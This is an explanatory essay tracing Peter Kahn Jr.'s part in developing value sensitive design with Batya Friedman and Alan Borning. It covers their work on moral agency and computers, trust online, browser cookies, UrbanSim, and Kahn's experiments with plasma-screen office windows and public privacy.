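# Peter H. Kahn Jr. and the Development of Value Sensitive Design

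## 1988 to 1999: how Friedman and Kahn came to study values in computing

Value sensitive design is an approach to designing technology that takes account of human values throughout the design process. It developed in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and it combines philosophical analysis with studies of the people a technology affects and of the technology itself. Its founders use the word "value" broadly. In *Value Sensitive Design*, an early draft of their standard statement of the approach, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) defined a value as what a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. They gave most attention to values with moral weight, such as privacy, fairness and human welfare.

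Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, named value sensitive design and led the work on it. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, joined later. Peter H. Kahn Jr., a psychologist, received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1988, according to *Peter Kahn*, a profile on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). He later held a chair in psychology at the University of Washington.

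Friedman had trained at Berkeley too. In the preface to *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), she and her co-author, the information scientist David Hendry, name the psychologist Elliot Turiel and the anthropologist John Ogbu as her teachers. Kahn published work with Turiel in 1988 on children's ideas of trust. So Friedman and Kahn both came to computers from the study of moral development. Their early work is easier to understand with some knowledge of Turiel's.

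Turiel studies how people tell one kind of social rule from another. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, and Jean Piaget before him held that young children treat all rules alike, as things that adults impose and enforce. Turiel doubted this and designed an interview to test it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail. The interviewer tells a child about a small incident, such as one pupil pushing another off a swing or a pupil coming to school in pyjamas, and asks whether it was wrong. The interviewer then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, if the head teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another country, and finally asks why. Turiel counts the judgement as moral if the child thinks the act would be wrong in all these cases, and as conventional if the child thinks it would be acceptable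 without the rule. He expects children to justify moral judgements by referring to harm, injustice or somebody's rights. Most children make this distinction by their fourth birthday, often earlier.

Two limits of this research matter for what followed. First, Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that Turiel's definition of morality fits Western societies better than others, because people elsewhere count many more kinds of offence as moral. Second, the interview shows which matters people regard as moral, not whether their judgements are right, and researchers in the tradition have sometimes confused the two.

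### The 1992 argument

In *Human agency and responsible computing*, Friedman and Kahn (1992) observed that people tend to ask about responsibility in computing after something has gone wrong. One of their examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave cancer patients overdoses. They wanted responsible computing to mean more than damage control, so they first asked what kind of thing can be responsible for an action at all. The philosopher John Weckert later reprinted the paper in *Computer Ethics* (2007).

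Friedman and Kahn's test case was a closed-loop drug system in intensive care, which monitors a patient and adjusts the dose without human intervention. Such a system may check fewer variables than a doctor at the bedside would, or treat an unusual patient whom its programmers did not foresee, and so give the wrong drug. The two asked whether the system would then be even partly to blame.

Friedman and Kahn approached this by comparing two cases in which a boulder kills a hiker. In the first, the ground settles and the boulder rolls. In the second, a person freely pushes it, wanting the hiker dead and understanding what a boulder of that weight will do. Only in the second case can anyone be held responsible. They attributed the difference to intentionality, meaning the capacity for beliefs, desires, understanding, intentions and will. The question about the drug system therefore becomes whether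 a computer can have intentional states.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had written that a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot or too cold. Friedman and Kahn saw two ways to interpret this. The first is that people are like machines, and their beliefs and choices are by-products that cause nothing. Friedman and Kahn conceded that nobody can refute this outright, just as nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat. But they saw no positive reason to believe it, and anyone who lived by it would have to give up the difference between intended and accidental harm. The second interpretation is that machines have beliefs in the same sense that people do. Friedman and Kahn countered this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines himself in a room, following an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols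 so successfully that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. On this argument, a computer likewise handles symbols by their shape and attaches no meaning to them.

Friedman and Kahn concluded that people can be moral agents and computers cannot. The claim about computers depends on Searle's Chinese room argument, which had attracted 26 published commentaries and much later dispute. Friedman and Kahn did not go through the replies; they thought Searle had defended himself well. They also limited their claim to computers "as we can conceive of them today", so someone has to make the case again for each later kind of machine. By contrast, John Snapper, the philosopher from whom they had taken the worry about drug systems, set out a model in *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care* (2009) under which one can hold a computer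 responsible for certain kinds of error.

The boulder story leaves out carelessness. One version describes a murder and the other a natural rockfall, but most computer accidents are neither. Nobody at the bedside or the software company means to hurt the patient, and people usually want to know who was careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causing a harm, being liable for it, and having the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct. Friedman and Kahn's argument about machines concerns the third. Ruling out the computer as morally responsible does not establish which programmer, manager or doctor is, a difficulty that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands.

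The practical half of the paper is more convincing. Friedman and Kahn described two mistakes that a design can encourage. People may lose the sense that they are the ones acting, because the system leaves them only mechanical tasks whose purpose they hardly see. Or they may treat the system as an agent and assign it some of the blame. Only the second worry depends on computers lacking intentions, since a nurse whom a system has reduced to pressing buttons has lost some sense of acting whether or not the computer has intentions.

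They then looked at three practices, starting with designs that present a computer as a person. Some adults had confided in DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s, as if it were human, and children interviewed by the sociologist Sherry Turkle had accused an electronic noughts-and-crosses game of cheating. In a more worrying case, a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant, operators advised by an expert system expected it to "know" that the cooling had failed, although their instructors had explained its limits beforehand. Friedman and Kahn recommended interfaces that give users objects to handle instead of a partner to talk to, such as a desktop where users drag files to a picture of a trash can. Their evidence is slightly weaker than their conclusion. The plant operators overrated the system's abilities, but nothing in the account suggests that they held it morally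 responsible or that a human-like interface had misled them.

The second practice was delegating decisions, and their example again came from intensive care. APACHE, short for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, was a computer model that they described as determining when to withdraw life support. Hospitals had not yet used it clinically. They wrote that if it ran as a closed loop and switched off life support itself, it would look to the family like a purposeful decision-maker, and the staff could distance themselves from the decision to end a life. In *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients*, Chang, Lee and Jacobs (1989), who were among the researchers involved, had compared daily survival forecasts by clinicians and nurses with a computer's analysis of trends, and they insisted that a computer's prediction should never dictate the decision.

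Friedman and Kahn doubted that this safeguard would last. If the recommendations kept turning out well, staff would come to trust them and then act on them more or less automatically. Eventually, a doctor who challenged APACHE would in effect be challenging the medical community. A person would still sign off each decision, but APACHE would effectively be making it. This is the strongest passage in the paper, and it requires no view about machine minds. However, it is a forecast about a ward that Friedman and Kahn asked readers to imagine, not one they had observed.

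A former employee of the company behind APACHE recalled, in InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, that in the 1990s the software was a decision-support package that predicted mortality, length of stay and the resources needed to keep a patient alive. Friedman and Kahn had feared that this kind of advisory use would drift into deference, but the recollection contains no evidence about whether doctors came to defer to APACHE. Cummings extended their concern to military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warning that accountability could erode if software weakens users' sense of their own moral agency.

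Their remedy was participatory design, in which future users help shape a system from the start. They cited a project in which hospital nurses helped decide what problems a new record-keeping system should solve and how. Taking part may well leave those nurses feeling responsible for the result, but it is less clear how it would prevent deference from building up years later among staff who had no part in the design.

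Teaching was the third practice. GREATERP, a tutoring program for beginners in the programming language LISP, interrupted students as soon as they entered something it classed as incorrect and sent them back to its own solution, even where theirs might have worked. Friedman and Kahn objected that this shifted responsibility for learning from the student to the program, so that a student who failed could conclude that the software had failed to teach. They preferred spreadsheets, databases and word processors, because students decide what to use them for, and they suggested that pupils write the privacy policy for their own school e-mail. Whether students taught by GREATERP felt less responsible is a psychological question, and Friedman and Kahn ended by calling for research of that kind. They wrote that philosophy seldom explains how or why such problems arise in practice. The methods they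 proposed included interviews about hypothetical cases, based on the work of Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel.

### The 1995 interviews

Friedman, by then at Colby College in Maine, took up the proposal without Kahn, with her student Lynette Millett as co-author. For *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates at a Californian research university for an hour and a half each. They had tried to recruit an equal number of women, but too few had enrolled in the subject.

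The study's design clearly draws on Turiel's work. Each student heard about two computer errors. One gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and the other caused a system that rated job seekers to reject a qualified worker. The interviewers then varied the amount of human control. In one version the system ran by itself, in another a person with little authority or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, operated it, and in a third a person with authority and expertise, such as the attending physician, oversaw it. For each version, they asked whom or what the student blamed, and why.

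Of the 29 students, 79% judged that computers can make decisions and 45% that they can have intentions. 83% attributed at least one of these aspects of agency to computers. On average, 21% consistently held the computer morally responsible for the error.

The students' reasons make both figures look less dramatic. Everyone who said that computers make decisions added that they do so differently from people, and nearly all the students, on either side of the question, described computers as systems that follow rules or lack free will. Their disagreement was mostly about whether the word "decision" fits such a system. The students who credited computers with intentions could not explain what they meant, even when pressed. Of the justifications for blaming the computer, 96% referred to its part in causing the harm, whereas 80% of those for blaming people referred to a failure to perform as well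 as one could reasonably expect. Students who blamed the computer may therefore often have meant that it helped cause the harm, not that it was negligent.

The degree of human control made no significant difference to how students assigned blame to the computer. At most six students blamed the computer, however, so the study could hardly have detected the greater blame for the fully automatic system that the 1992 argument suggests. Friedman and Millett advised designers to build systems that show users which person is responsible for the results, and that the machine never is. The advice is sensible, but they had not tested it by comparing interfaces. Their study did show that some people blame computers even when they know how computers work.

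### The name and the laboratory

The name appeared a year later, in 1996, in "Value-sensitive design", an article Friedman wrote alone for the magazine *interactions*. The same year she and Nissenbaum published a study of bias in 17 computer systems, arguing that systems should be judged on freedom from bias as well as on reliability and efficiency. In 1997 she gathered much of this work in an edited volume, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*. It reprinted the paper with Kahn, included the research with Millett, and devoted one part to "Practicing Value-Sensitive Design". Kahn's share in these years was small, and the Value Sensitive Design Lab's list *All publications, sorted by year* has nothing new by him between the 1992 paper and 2000.

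Friedman and Kahn joined Borning at the University of Washington only in 1999, although accounts of the approach often have them starting it there in the late 1980s or early 1990s. The title page of the 1992 paper, as Weckert reprints it, lists Friedman at Mills College in Oakland, California, and Kahn at the University of Houston, and already gives Colby College as Friedman's mailing address. At the University of Washington, the two founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab, which drew on the information school and the departments of psychology and computer science. In May 1999, Friedman also held a workshop in Washington, DC, funded by the US National Science Foundation, to set a research agenda. Nissenbaum and three others attended. Kahn did not, but he took part in a larger workshop in Seattle the following year.

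This chronology comes largely from the preface to the 2019 book, in which Friedman and Hendry trace the roots of the method to the 1992 paper. They see the beginnings of the three kinds of investigation that the approach later combined in the paper's analysis of agency, its attention to technical features and its closing call for research on people's moral psychology. The reading is fair, although in 1992 the research on people was still only a proposal. In their acknowledgements, they name Kahn among the early collaborators and give their warmest thanks to Borning, who they believe contributed more to value sensitive design over the years than anyone else.

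## 2000 to 2006: the framework that Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out

Between 2000 and 2006, Friedman, Kahn and Borning turned value sensitive design into a method that other researchers could follow, through a series of overlapping texts. The first was a magazine article on trust, which Friedman and Kahn wrote with a doctoral student, Daniel Howe, and published in December 2000. A technical report by Friedman and colleagues, *Value Sensitive Design: Theory and Methods*, followed in 2002, and the draft of June 2003 has the same title. Friedman and Kahn also published a handbook chapter in 2003, "Human values, ethics, and design". According to Friedman and Hendry, the chapter placed an early account of the approach within a wider discussion of how values enter technology, what related approaches offer and what professional ethics requires. In 2006, Friedman, Kahn and Borning published the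 standard statement of the approach, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a revision of the 2003 draft for a volume on management information systems. Two later collections reprinted it, in 2008 and 2013.

### Trust online

Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000), in *Trust Online*, addressed two opposing complaints about the early web. Some commentators thought the public too trusting, because people downloaded software without thinking about it. Others thought it not trusting enough, because people refused to shop online even where payment was safe. To judge between these views, the three took a definition of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier. People trust when others could harm them and they believe that the others will not. To trust well, people therefore have to judge how much harm is possible, how much goodwill the other party has, and whether a particular harm falls within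 the relationship. Engineers who have met the current earthquake standard, for example, have not betrayed anyone's trust if an exceptional earthquake still brings the building down.

On this definition, nobody can trust a machine, because a machine has no good will. "People trust people, not technology", they wrote, extending the 1992 argument that computers lack intentions. They gave a practical answer to the objection that everyone speaks of trusting a car's brakes. If a remote server fails and someone loses data, calling this a violation of trust leads people to look for moral remedies when they need a technical one. A second objection was that a system as complex as the internet creates an atmosphere of trust and so takes part in the relationship. They replied that people look to their surroundings for clues about each other's good will, but that this does not make the surroundings a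 party to the relationship.

The answer about the server works for a simple fault, but less well if the server failed because its owner skimped on maintenance, since the technical failure is then also a failure of good will. Designers can still use the definition to check whether users can tell who is behind a system and what that person or company is likely to do.

Friedman and colleagues then went through ten characteristics of online interaction that affect trust, including security, insurance and reputation. Another was misleading symbols, such as the seal of approval that the organisation TRUSTe gave to any website that followed its own posted privacy policy, even if that policy did not protect users' privacy. Two others, anonymity and accountability, conflict. People have less reason to behave well when nobody can trace them, but tracing them reduces their privacy. A designer who tries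 to increase trust will therefore often have to weigh it against other values.

### The three investigations

The 2006 chapter divides the work into three kinds of investigation. A conceptual investigation is philosophical analysis of who is affected by a design, which values are at stake and what those values mean. Friedman and colleagues used the work on trust as their example. They reserved the word "trust" for a relationship between people, while a US advisory board had used it for systems that perform as expected. Teams using these different definitions would measure different things and could not compare their results. Conceptual work also covers trade-offs, such as whether a moral value like privacy should outweigh a preference about a system's appearance.

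In an empirical investigation, researchers study the people who use a technology or are affected by it, and can use any social science method. They might ask how people rank competing values, whether people do what they say they do, or what incentives a company gives its designers.

A technical investigation looks at the technology itself. Researchers can study how an existing system's properties help or hinder a value. For instance, some office video systems protect colleagues' privacy by showing them only as a blur, while others show clearly who is present and what they are doing. Researchers can also build a system to support a value. One designer wrote a notification service in which a person's wish for privacy overrode the group's wish to know what that person was doing.

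The investigations inform one another and follow no fixed order. Researchers use conceptual analysis to set the criteria for judging a technology and to choose the topics to raise with the people it affects. Those people's answers may show that the analysis missed something, and building the system may reveal an unexpected conflict. The researchers then revise the earlier work.

### Stakeholders, design and use

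Much of the conceptual work consists of deciding whose interests count. A direct stakeholder is a person or organisation that interacts with a system or its output, and an indirect stakeholder is anyone else affected by its use. Friedman and colleagues pointed out that designers of computerised medical records had attended to the hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses who handle the records, but had given too little attention to the privacy of patients, who do not handle them. In Kahn's study of video windows for offices, the indirect stakeholders were the passers-by on camera.

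Direct and indirect stakeholders are roles, and one person can have both. An urban planner who uses a simulation to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder, and she is also an indirect one if she lives in the city being simulated. The roles also don't indicate how much power a person has, since workers on an assembly line may use a system every day without any control over it. Friedman and colleagues referred readers to participatory design for ways of equalising power between groups.

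Friedman, Kahn and Borning acknowledged that some designs affect almost everyone, and advised giving priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. The rule is workable, but it does little for small groups that face moderate harm.

The framework also depends on a view about how values get into technology, which Friedman and colleagues called the interactional position. On this view, design makes some values easier to realise and others harder, while actual use depends on people's goals. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a ladle. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation hold its staff accountable but makes privacy difficult. *Trust Online* had already used the calendar example, alongside a hammer, so the position was in place by 2000.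 It differs from the view that designers build values into a device, and from the view that social forces determine what the device comes to mean.

The method needs both technical study of the device and empirical study of its users because, on this position, neither designers nor society alone settles everything.

Friedman and colleagues listed eight features that together distinguish their approach. Three are the combined investigations, the two classes of stakeholder and the interactional position. The approach also aims to influence design early and extends beyond the workplace to homes, schools, commerce, online communities and public life. It covers all values, especially moral ones, whereas participatory design had concentrated on participation and democracy. The last two features are the claim that certain values are universal and the distinction between usability and moral values.

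Usability means that a system is easy to learn and use, behaves consistently and recovers easily from errors. Friedman and colleagues borrowed an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen to show that usability is not enough. A system that detects benefit fraud by asking applicants many personal questions and looking for inconsistencies in the answers could be very usable and still be unacceptable because it invades their privacy.

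In the 2003 draft, Friedman and colleagues had gone further, describing four ways in which usability and moral values can be related. An interface that adapts easily to its user may serve both. A highly usable surveillance system sacrifices privacy to usability, while a browser that asks about every cookie supports consent but is too annoying to use. In a national election, voting machines must be usable for the election to be fair, because every citizen has to be able to operate them. They left this passage out in 2006, which is a pity, since it is more useful to a designer than the distinction alone.

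### The table of values

After designers identify harms and benefits, they have to say which values these involve. To help them, the 2006 chapter includes a table of 13 values that often matter in system design. Nine come largely from moral theories of duty and of consequences: accountability, autonomy, freedom from bias, human welfare, informed consent, ownership and property, privacy, trust and universal usability. Friedman and colleagues added courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability because of their connection with system design. They noted that the values overlap and the list is incomplete.

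Each value has a short working definition. Human welfare is "people's physical, material, and psychological well-being". Privacy is a person's claim or right to decide which information about them other people may receive. Autonomy means being able to make one's own decisions and plans, and to act on them, in ways one believes will serve one's goals.

The definition of autonomy refers to what people believe will help them, so someone misled by a website may still count as acting autonomously. A designer who wanted to rule out deception would need another value from the table, such as informed consent. Friedman and colleagues defined accountability as the ability to trace an action to a particular person or institution, citing the 1992 paper and the 1995 interviews. This is narrower than the moral responsibility that Friedman and Kahn had discussed in 1992.

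### Cookies and informed consent

The main worked example concerns cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser and reads on later visits to recognise the user. Friedman ran the project with the computer scientist Edward Felten and others. In 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites collecting personally identifying information neither told users they were doing so nor asked for consent. In a Harris poll, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

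The team began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent. They drew on the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, and arrived at five criteria. *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online* (2001), a University of Washington computer science lecture, explains them. Disclosure means stating the likely benefits and harms, what information a site collects, who will see it, how long the site will keep it and what it is for. Comprehension means the user interprets this correctly. Voluntariness rules out coercion, including the less obvious kind that arises when people have only one reasonable way to get a service they need. Competence is the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent, which is a particular concern with young users. Agreement requires a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later.

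*Cookies and web browser design*, by Millett, Friedman and Felten, was a technical investigation of existing products. It applied these criteria to five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. In April 1995, Netscape 1.1 accepted cookies without showing them to the user or offering a way to refuse them. By summer 1996, users of both browsers could decline cookies one at a time. A year later, they could turn cookies off altogether, and Netscape also let them accept some classes of cookie and refuse others. Internet Explorer 5.0 added a similar choice in 1999, but tied it to security zones, only one of which showed users what the cookie setting was.

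Despite this progress, Millett and colleagues identified six remaining problems. Browsers still did not explain what a cookie was for or how it might harm or benefit the user. Users had to go through at least three levels of menus to change the settings. Internet Explorer users who did not want third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site being visited, had to decline them one by one. Users could not control how long a cookie lasted. Both browsers still accepted all cookies by default, so a beginner in 1999 had the same experience as one in 1995. Finally, neither browser told users when a site wanted to use a cookie rather than store one.

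The team had remedies for most of these, such as extra fields in the dialog box for a cookie's purpose, benefits and risks. For the last problem, the University of Washington lecture shows only three question marks in place of a remedy. The lecturer concluded that some remedies were difficult or no longer possible because they required changes outside the browser. The lecturer also concluded that it is much easier to protect a value from the start than to add it to an existing design. This supports the framework's emphasis on starting early, though it comes from only one technology.

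The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. They added a sidebar in which a coloured entry appeared whenever a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened information about that cookie and tools to manage it. Users could thus stay peripherally aware of cookies while browsing.

While testing versions of this design, the researchers found that they needed another criterion, minimal distraction. They saw two dangers in asking for consent too often. People who face many trivial requests may be numb by the time an important one arrives, and if the requests become an intolerable nuisance, people accept or decline by rote. This is the clearest case in the chapter of the three kinds of investigation working together, because an empirical investigation of a technical design changed the project's original concept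 of informed consent.

It is harder to tell whether the sidebar improved consent. In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues called the project a proof of concept and gave no figures on how many people tried the browser or how much better they understood cookies. An entry appeared only when a site set a cookie, so the sidebar seems better suited to withdrawing consent than to giving it beforehand.

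### UrbanSim

The designers could concentrate on one value in their work on cookies, but not in their work on UrbanSim, a simulation that Borning developed with the planning researcher Paul Waddell. UrbanSim predicts how a city will develop over 20 years or more under different policies, such as building a railway line or limiting urban growth. Some of the people affected care most about walkable neighbourhoods or affordable housing, and others about property rights, room for business or minimal government.

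The team separated the values that the designers would deliberately support from those that stakeholders dispute. The team committed to supporting fairness (in particular, freedom from bias), accountability and democracy. They concluded from the commitment to democracy that the model must not favour or rule out any stakeholder's values in advance. The interface therefore offers a large collection of indicators, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year, and people choose the ones that matter to them.

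These commitments affected the engineering. Representing walking requires a finer spatial scale than representing driving, but a model without it would be biased towards cars and leave out some residents' main concern. For accountability, the team published the source code and tested the model against historical data. They started it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and compared its forecast of 1994 employment with the real figures. The correlation was 0.917 over a radius of one 150-metre grid cell. This is a good reason to take the forecasts seriously, although a model can predict jobs well and still leave out what some residents care about.

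Separating the values is sensible, but it does not make the designers neutral. Someone who thinks planning should be left to experts would dispute the commitment to democracy itself. Friedman and colleagues acknowledged this when they wrote that the system is "certainly not neutral with respect to democratic process".

### From the 2003 draft to the 2006 chapter

Most of the text is the same in the 2003 draft and the 2006 version, but several of the changes make the claims more modest. The draft listed 12 values, and the 2006 version added a thirteenth, courtesy. The bigger change was to the list's status. In 2003 Friedman, Kahn and Borning suggested that these values have "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process". In 2006 they moved the table of values from the theoretical part to the practical advice and called it a heuristic for suggesting values to consider.

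Both versions rest on the psychological proposition that certain values are universally held, although cultures express them differently. The example is privacy among the Inuit, whose conventions protect it even in an igloo, which lacks the separate rooms of most Western homes. One will find more variation in a value when describing it concretely and more agreement when describing it abstractly. In 2006, Friedman and colleagues added that the proposition is empirical, based on psychological and anthropological data, and not philosophical. They also limited it to certain values, since some are clearly specific to a culture.

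The second limit mostly makes explicit what the word "certain" already implied. The first matters more, because both versions also state that facts do not logically entail values. Evidence that every society protects privacy in some way gives a designer good reason to look for privacy concerns everywhere, but it cannot show how much weight privacy deserves against security or which form of privacy a design should support.

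### The parts connected with Kahn

Kahn co-wrote the whole 2006 chapter, but its citations connect some parts with him more closely than others. He also co-wrote the analysis of trust, which cites his 1988 study with Turiel to support using the word "trust" narrowly. For the universality claim, the chapter cites his 1999 book on people's relationship with nature, along with two works by Turiel.

The advice on interviewing refers to the same book. Friedman and colleagues warned that people cannot always reflect directly on their own concepts, so asking "What is trust?" may yield little. They recommended defining the topic, then asking about a hypothetical case, an everyday event or something the person has just done, and following up with "Why?". For example, an elderly person might object to a home video system that shows relatives who is visiting. Asked why, she might explain that she has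 a new friend who is none of their business. The method closely resembles how Turiel interviewed children and how Friedman and Millett interviewed students.

UrbanSim's categories of value draw partly on Kahn's research into environmental values, along with community projects and the policy literature. The draft named Borning and Friedman as directing value sensitive design in UrbanSim, and the 2006 chapter added Kahn. The Value Sensitive Design Lab lists him as a co-author of UrbanSim papers from 2004, 2006 and 2008. It doesn't list him on any of the cookie papers, and the chapter credits the cookie project to Friedman, Felten and their colleagues.

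Citations and authorship cannot show who had which idea. A citation identifies the published work that supports a claim, but the person who proposed including the claim may not have written that work. Friedman had also studied with Turiel, so the interview method and the belief in universal values could have come from her as easily as from Kahn. Kahn's absence from the cookie papers does not rule out that he influenced them in conversation, since he and Friedman were running a laboratory together by then.

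## 2001 to 2009: Kahn's experiments on windows, cameras and robot pets

Kahn's contribution is easier to identify in the laboratory's experiments than in the framework. He was first author of the main paper on office windows, and Medical Xpress (2008) named him as the research team's leader. Friedman co-wrote that paper and was first author of several of the other papers. The experiments served as the framework's empirical investigations, and most relied on the methods of Kahn's field, such as long interviews.

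### The plasma window

Many offices have no window, and Kahn and Friedman wanted to know whether a large screen showing the view outside could make up for this. They had some reason to hope so, because a hospital study cited in the 2006 chapter by Friedman and colleagues found that surgical patients recovered better with a view of trees than with a view of a brick wall. The Value Sensitive Design Research Lab's *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods* predicts that people would do best with a real view, next best with a screen and worst with a blank wall.

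The team used a university office overlooking a fountain and plaza. They left the window clear for one group and, for another, covered it with a 50-inch plasma screen showing almost the same view live from a high-definition camera on the roof. For a third group they drew curtains across the whole wall. According to a synopsis by The Center for Health Design (2015), which promotes research-based design of healthcare buildings, the participants were 90 undergraduates aged 18 to 34, with 30 in each group. They waited five minutes, did a proofreading task and three creative tasks (one was to think of unusual uses for a tin can), then waited again. Hearing the instructions for each activity raised their heart rates slightly, and the researchers measured how quickly the rate fell during the activity's first minute. They also filmed each participant's face to record, second by second, when the person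 looked at the window, screen or wall. A 50-minute interview followed.

The 2006 chapter gave only preliminary trends. Participants looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but when they gazed for 30 seconds or more, the real window helped them recover better. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues published the final results in *A Plasma Display Window?* (2008), and the trends held. Heart rates recovered faster with the glass window than with the blank wall, but no faster with the screen than with the wall, although the laboratory had predicted that the screen would come second. The longer people looked through the glass, the faster their heart rates tended to fall, and the screen had no such effect. People looked at the screen as often as at the window, but for less time.

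The comparison between glass and screen has some weaknesses. Because the screen took so much work to install, the team ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks of the summer and all the glass sessions in the last five, and so could not assign people to the three groups at random. They ran half of the wall sessions in each period, which is a partial safeguard. The glass was also the only condition that let in daylight, which may itself be good for people. The amount of light in the glass sessions made no significant difference to recovery, but a window that let in light without a view would have been a better test. With 30 people in a group, the researchers could also easily have missed a small benefit from the screen.

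It is also unclear why the screen failed. The cause may have been technical, since a flat picture does not shift as the viewer moves and the screen had visible pixels. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the researchers put more weight on the participants' knowledge that the view was less "real". The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it included no group that mistook the screen for a window.

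A companion study had more favourable results. Friedman, Kahn and three colleagues installed screens in seven windowless university offices for 16 weeks and collected 652 pages of interviews, journal entries and e-mails. The occupants reported feeling better, thinking better and being more connected to nature and to the people around them. Reports from people who had just received a large and unusual screen are weaker evidence of a benefit than a measured change would be. But heart rate in the minute after a mild stress is also a narrow measure, and a screen could make an office more pleasant without affecting it.

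Kahn seems to have relied on both results. In Mongabay's *Replacing natural experiences with technology hurts humans and the natural world* (2009), he said, "If we compare it to no nature, technological nature works pretty well", and added that it seemed to provide fewer benefits than actual nature. His first claim fits the results from the seven offices but not the heart rates, which recovered no faster with the screen than with no nature.

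In *The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature*, Kahn, Severson and Ruckert (2009) placed this work within a larger argument about "technological nature", their term for technologies that mediate, augment or simulate the natural world, from wildlife films to robot animals. They worried that as people get used to such substitutes, each generation will expect less from nature without noticing the loss. They called this environmental generational amnesia. The window experiment gives some support to the premise that such substitutes are worse than real nature, but it cannot show that expectations fall over generations, since each participant spent about two hours in the office.

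### The Watcher and the Watched

Some occupants of the seven offices were uneasy about the privacy of the people on their screens. Kahn and Friedman had noticed this problem while planning the laboratory experiment, when they asked who would be affected besides the person in the office. The obvious group was anyone who crossed the plaza, since the camera showed them without their knowledge. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) describes the two studies that resulted.

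For the survey, researchers at a card table in the plaza recruited 750 people and told them that a camera was showing the plaza live in someone's office, with recognisable faces. To avoid prompting, the researchers asked for general reactions before mentioning privacy. Most people were unconcerned. Asked to describe their feelings, 85% chose at least one neutral description, such as "so what?", and 28% chose at least one negative one. When asked directly, 22% said that the display violated their privacy. The researchers also asked whether it would be all right to show the same pictures in each of seven places, from an office in the building to millions of homes around the world.

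| Survey answer | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display violates my privacy | 17% | 27% | 22% |
| I find the display troubling | 17% | 31% | 23% |
| Not all right in an office with a window in the building | 19% | 28% | 24% |
| Not all right in a flat half a mile away | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| Not all right in a flat in Tokyo | 35% | 57% | 46% |
| Not all right in millions of homes worldwide | 33% | 54% | 43% |

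The survey's best-known figure is that 55% voiced some concern. This matches the share who did not answer "all right" for all seven places, since 45% gave that answer for all seven. Someone who had no objection to the actual screen but disliked the idea of a viewer in Tokyo would therefore count as concerned. The figure is good evidence that many people see limits to what others may do with pictures taken in public, but much weaker evidence of opposition to the camera that was actually running, which only about a quarter objected to.

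More viewers did not make people more uncomfortable. Of the 294 people whose answers varied with the place, 80% objected to being watched from a single flat nearby, but only 66% objected to being watched from thousands of homes in the city. Friedman and colleagues suggested that when more people are watching, someone is more likely to help if needed. Another possible explanation, based on a remark in one of their interviews, is that a lone person who wants to watch strangers from a flat seems to have a motive.

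The team also interviewed 120 people, half of them women, in four groups of 30. One group was in the plaza, and another was in the office with the live screen. The other two were in the same office, one with the real window and one with closed curtains, and had to imagine the screen. The researchers could then compare the people watching with the people being watched.

Men objected far more often in the plaza than at the live screen. At most one of the 15 men at the screen objected to any of the seven uses, whereas between 13% and 40% of the men in the plaza did, depending on the use. Women objected about equally often in both positions. Kahn called this the surprising part, according to a University of Washington news release. The authors attributed it to women feeling more vulnerable than men, especially to physical danger and to psychological harm such as stalking, and carrying these concerns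 into more of their roles in life.

This is plausible, but the women's reasons support it only partly. When women at the screen objected, 61% of their objections appealed to informed consent, 8% to psychological well-being and none to physical safety. Women in the plaza mentioned psychological well-being more often, in 20% of their objections. There were too few answers for statistical tests, and people do not always state their deepest reason. Still, the simplest reading is that the women at the screen thought someone should have told the passers-by.

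The men who only imagined the screen objected about as often as the men in the plaza, and significantly more often than the men who had the screen in front of them. Perhaps men become less concerned once they benefit from a technology. Or perhaps the men at the screen could see that the picture showed less than they had feared, since some people there remarked that they could not make out faces. Either way, the finding is a problem for value sensitive design, which recommends asking people about hypothetical cases, because a designer who had interviewed only men imagining the screen would have overestimated how many would object when using it.

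A study of one plaza can refute the claim that people no longer expect any privacy in public and show differences between groups who answered the same questions there, but it cannot show what share of the public holds each view. More than half of those surveyed were aged 18 to 25, and all had been willing to stop at a card table. Friedman suggested in the news release that people accepted the display inside the building because they trusted the university, so a shopping centre with the same camera might have met more resistance. The researchers also conceded that asking about privacy rather than security may have inflated the concern. A follow-up in Stockholm found a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one American campus. The Value Sensitive Design Research Lab does not list Kahn as a co-author of the resulting paper.

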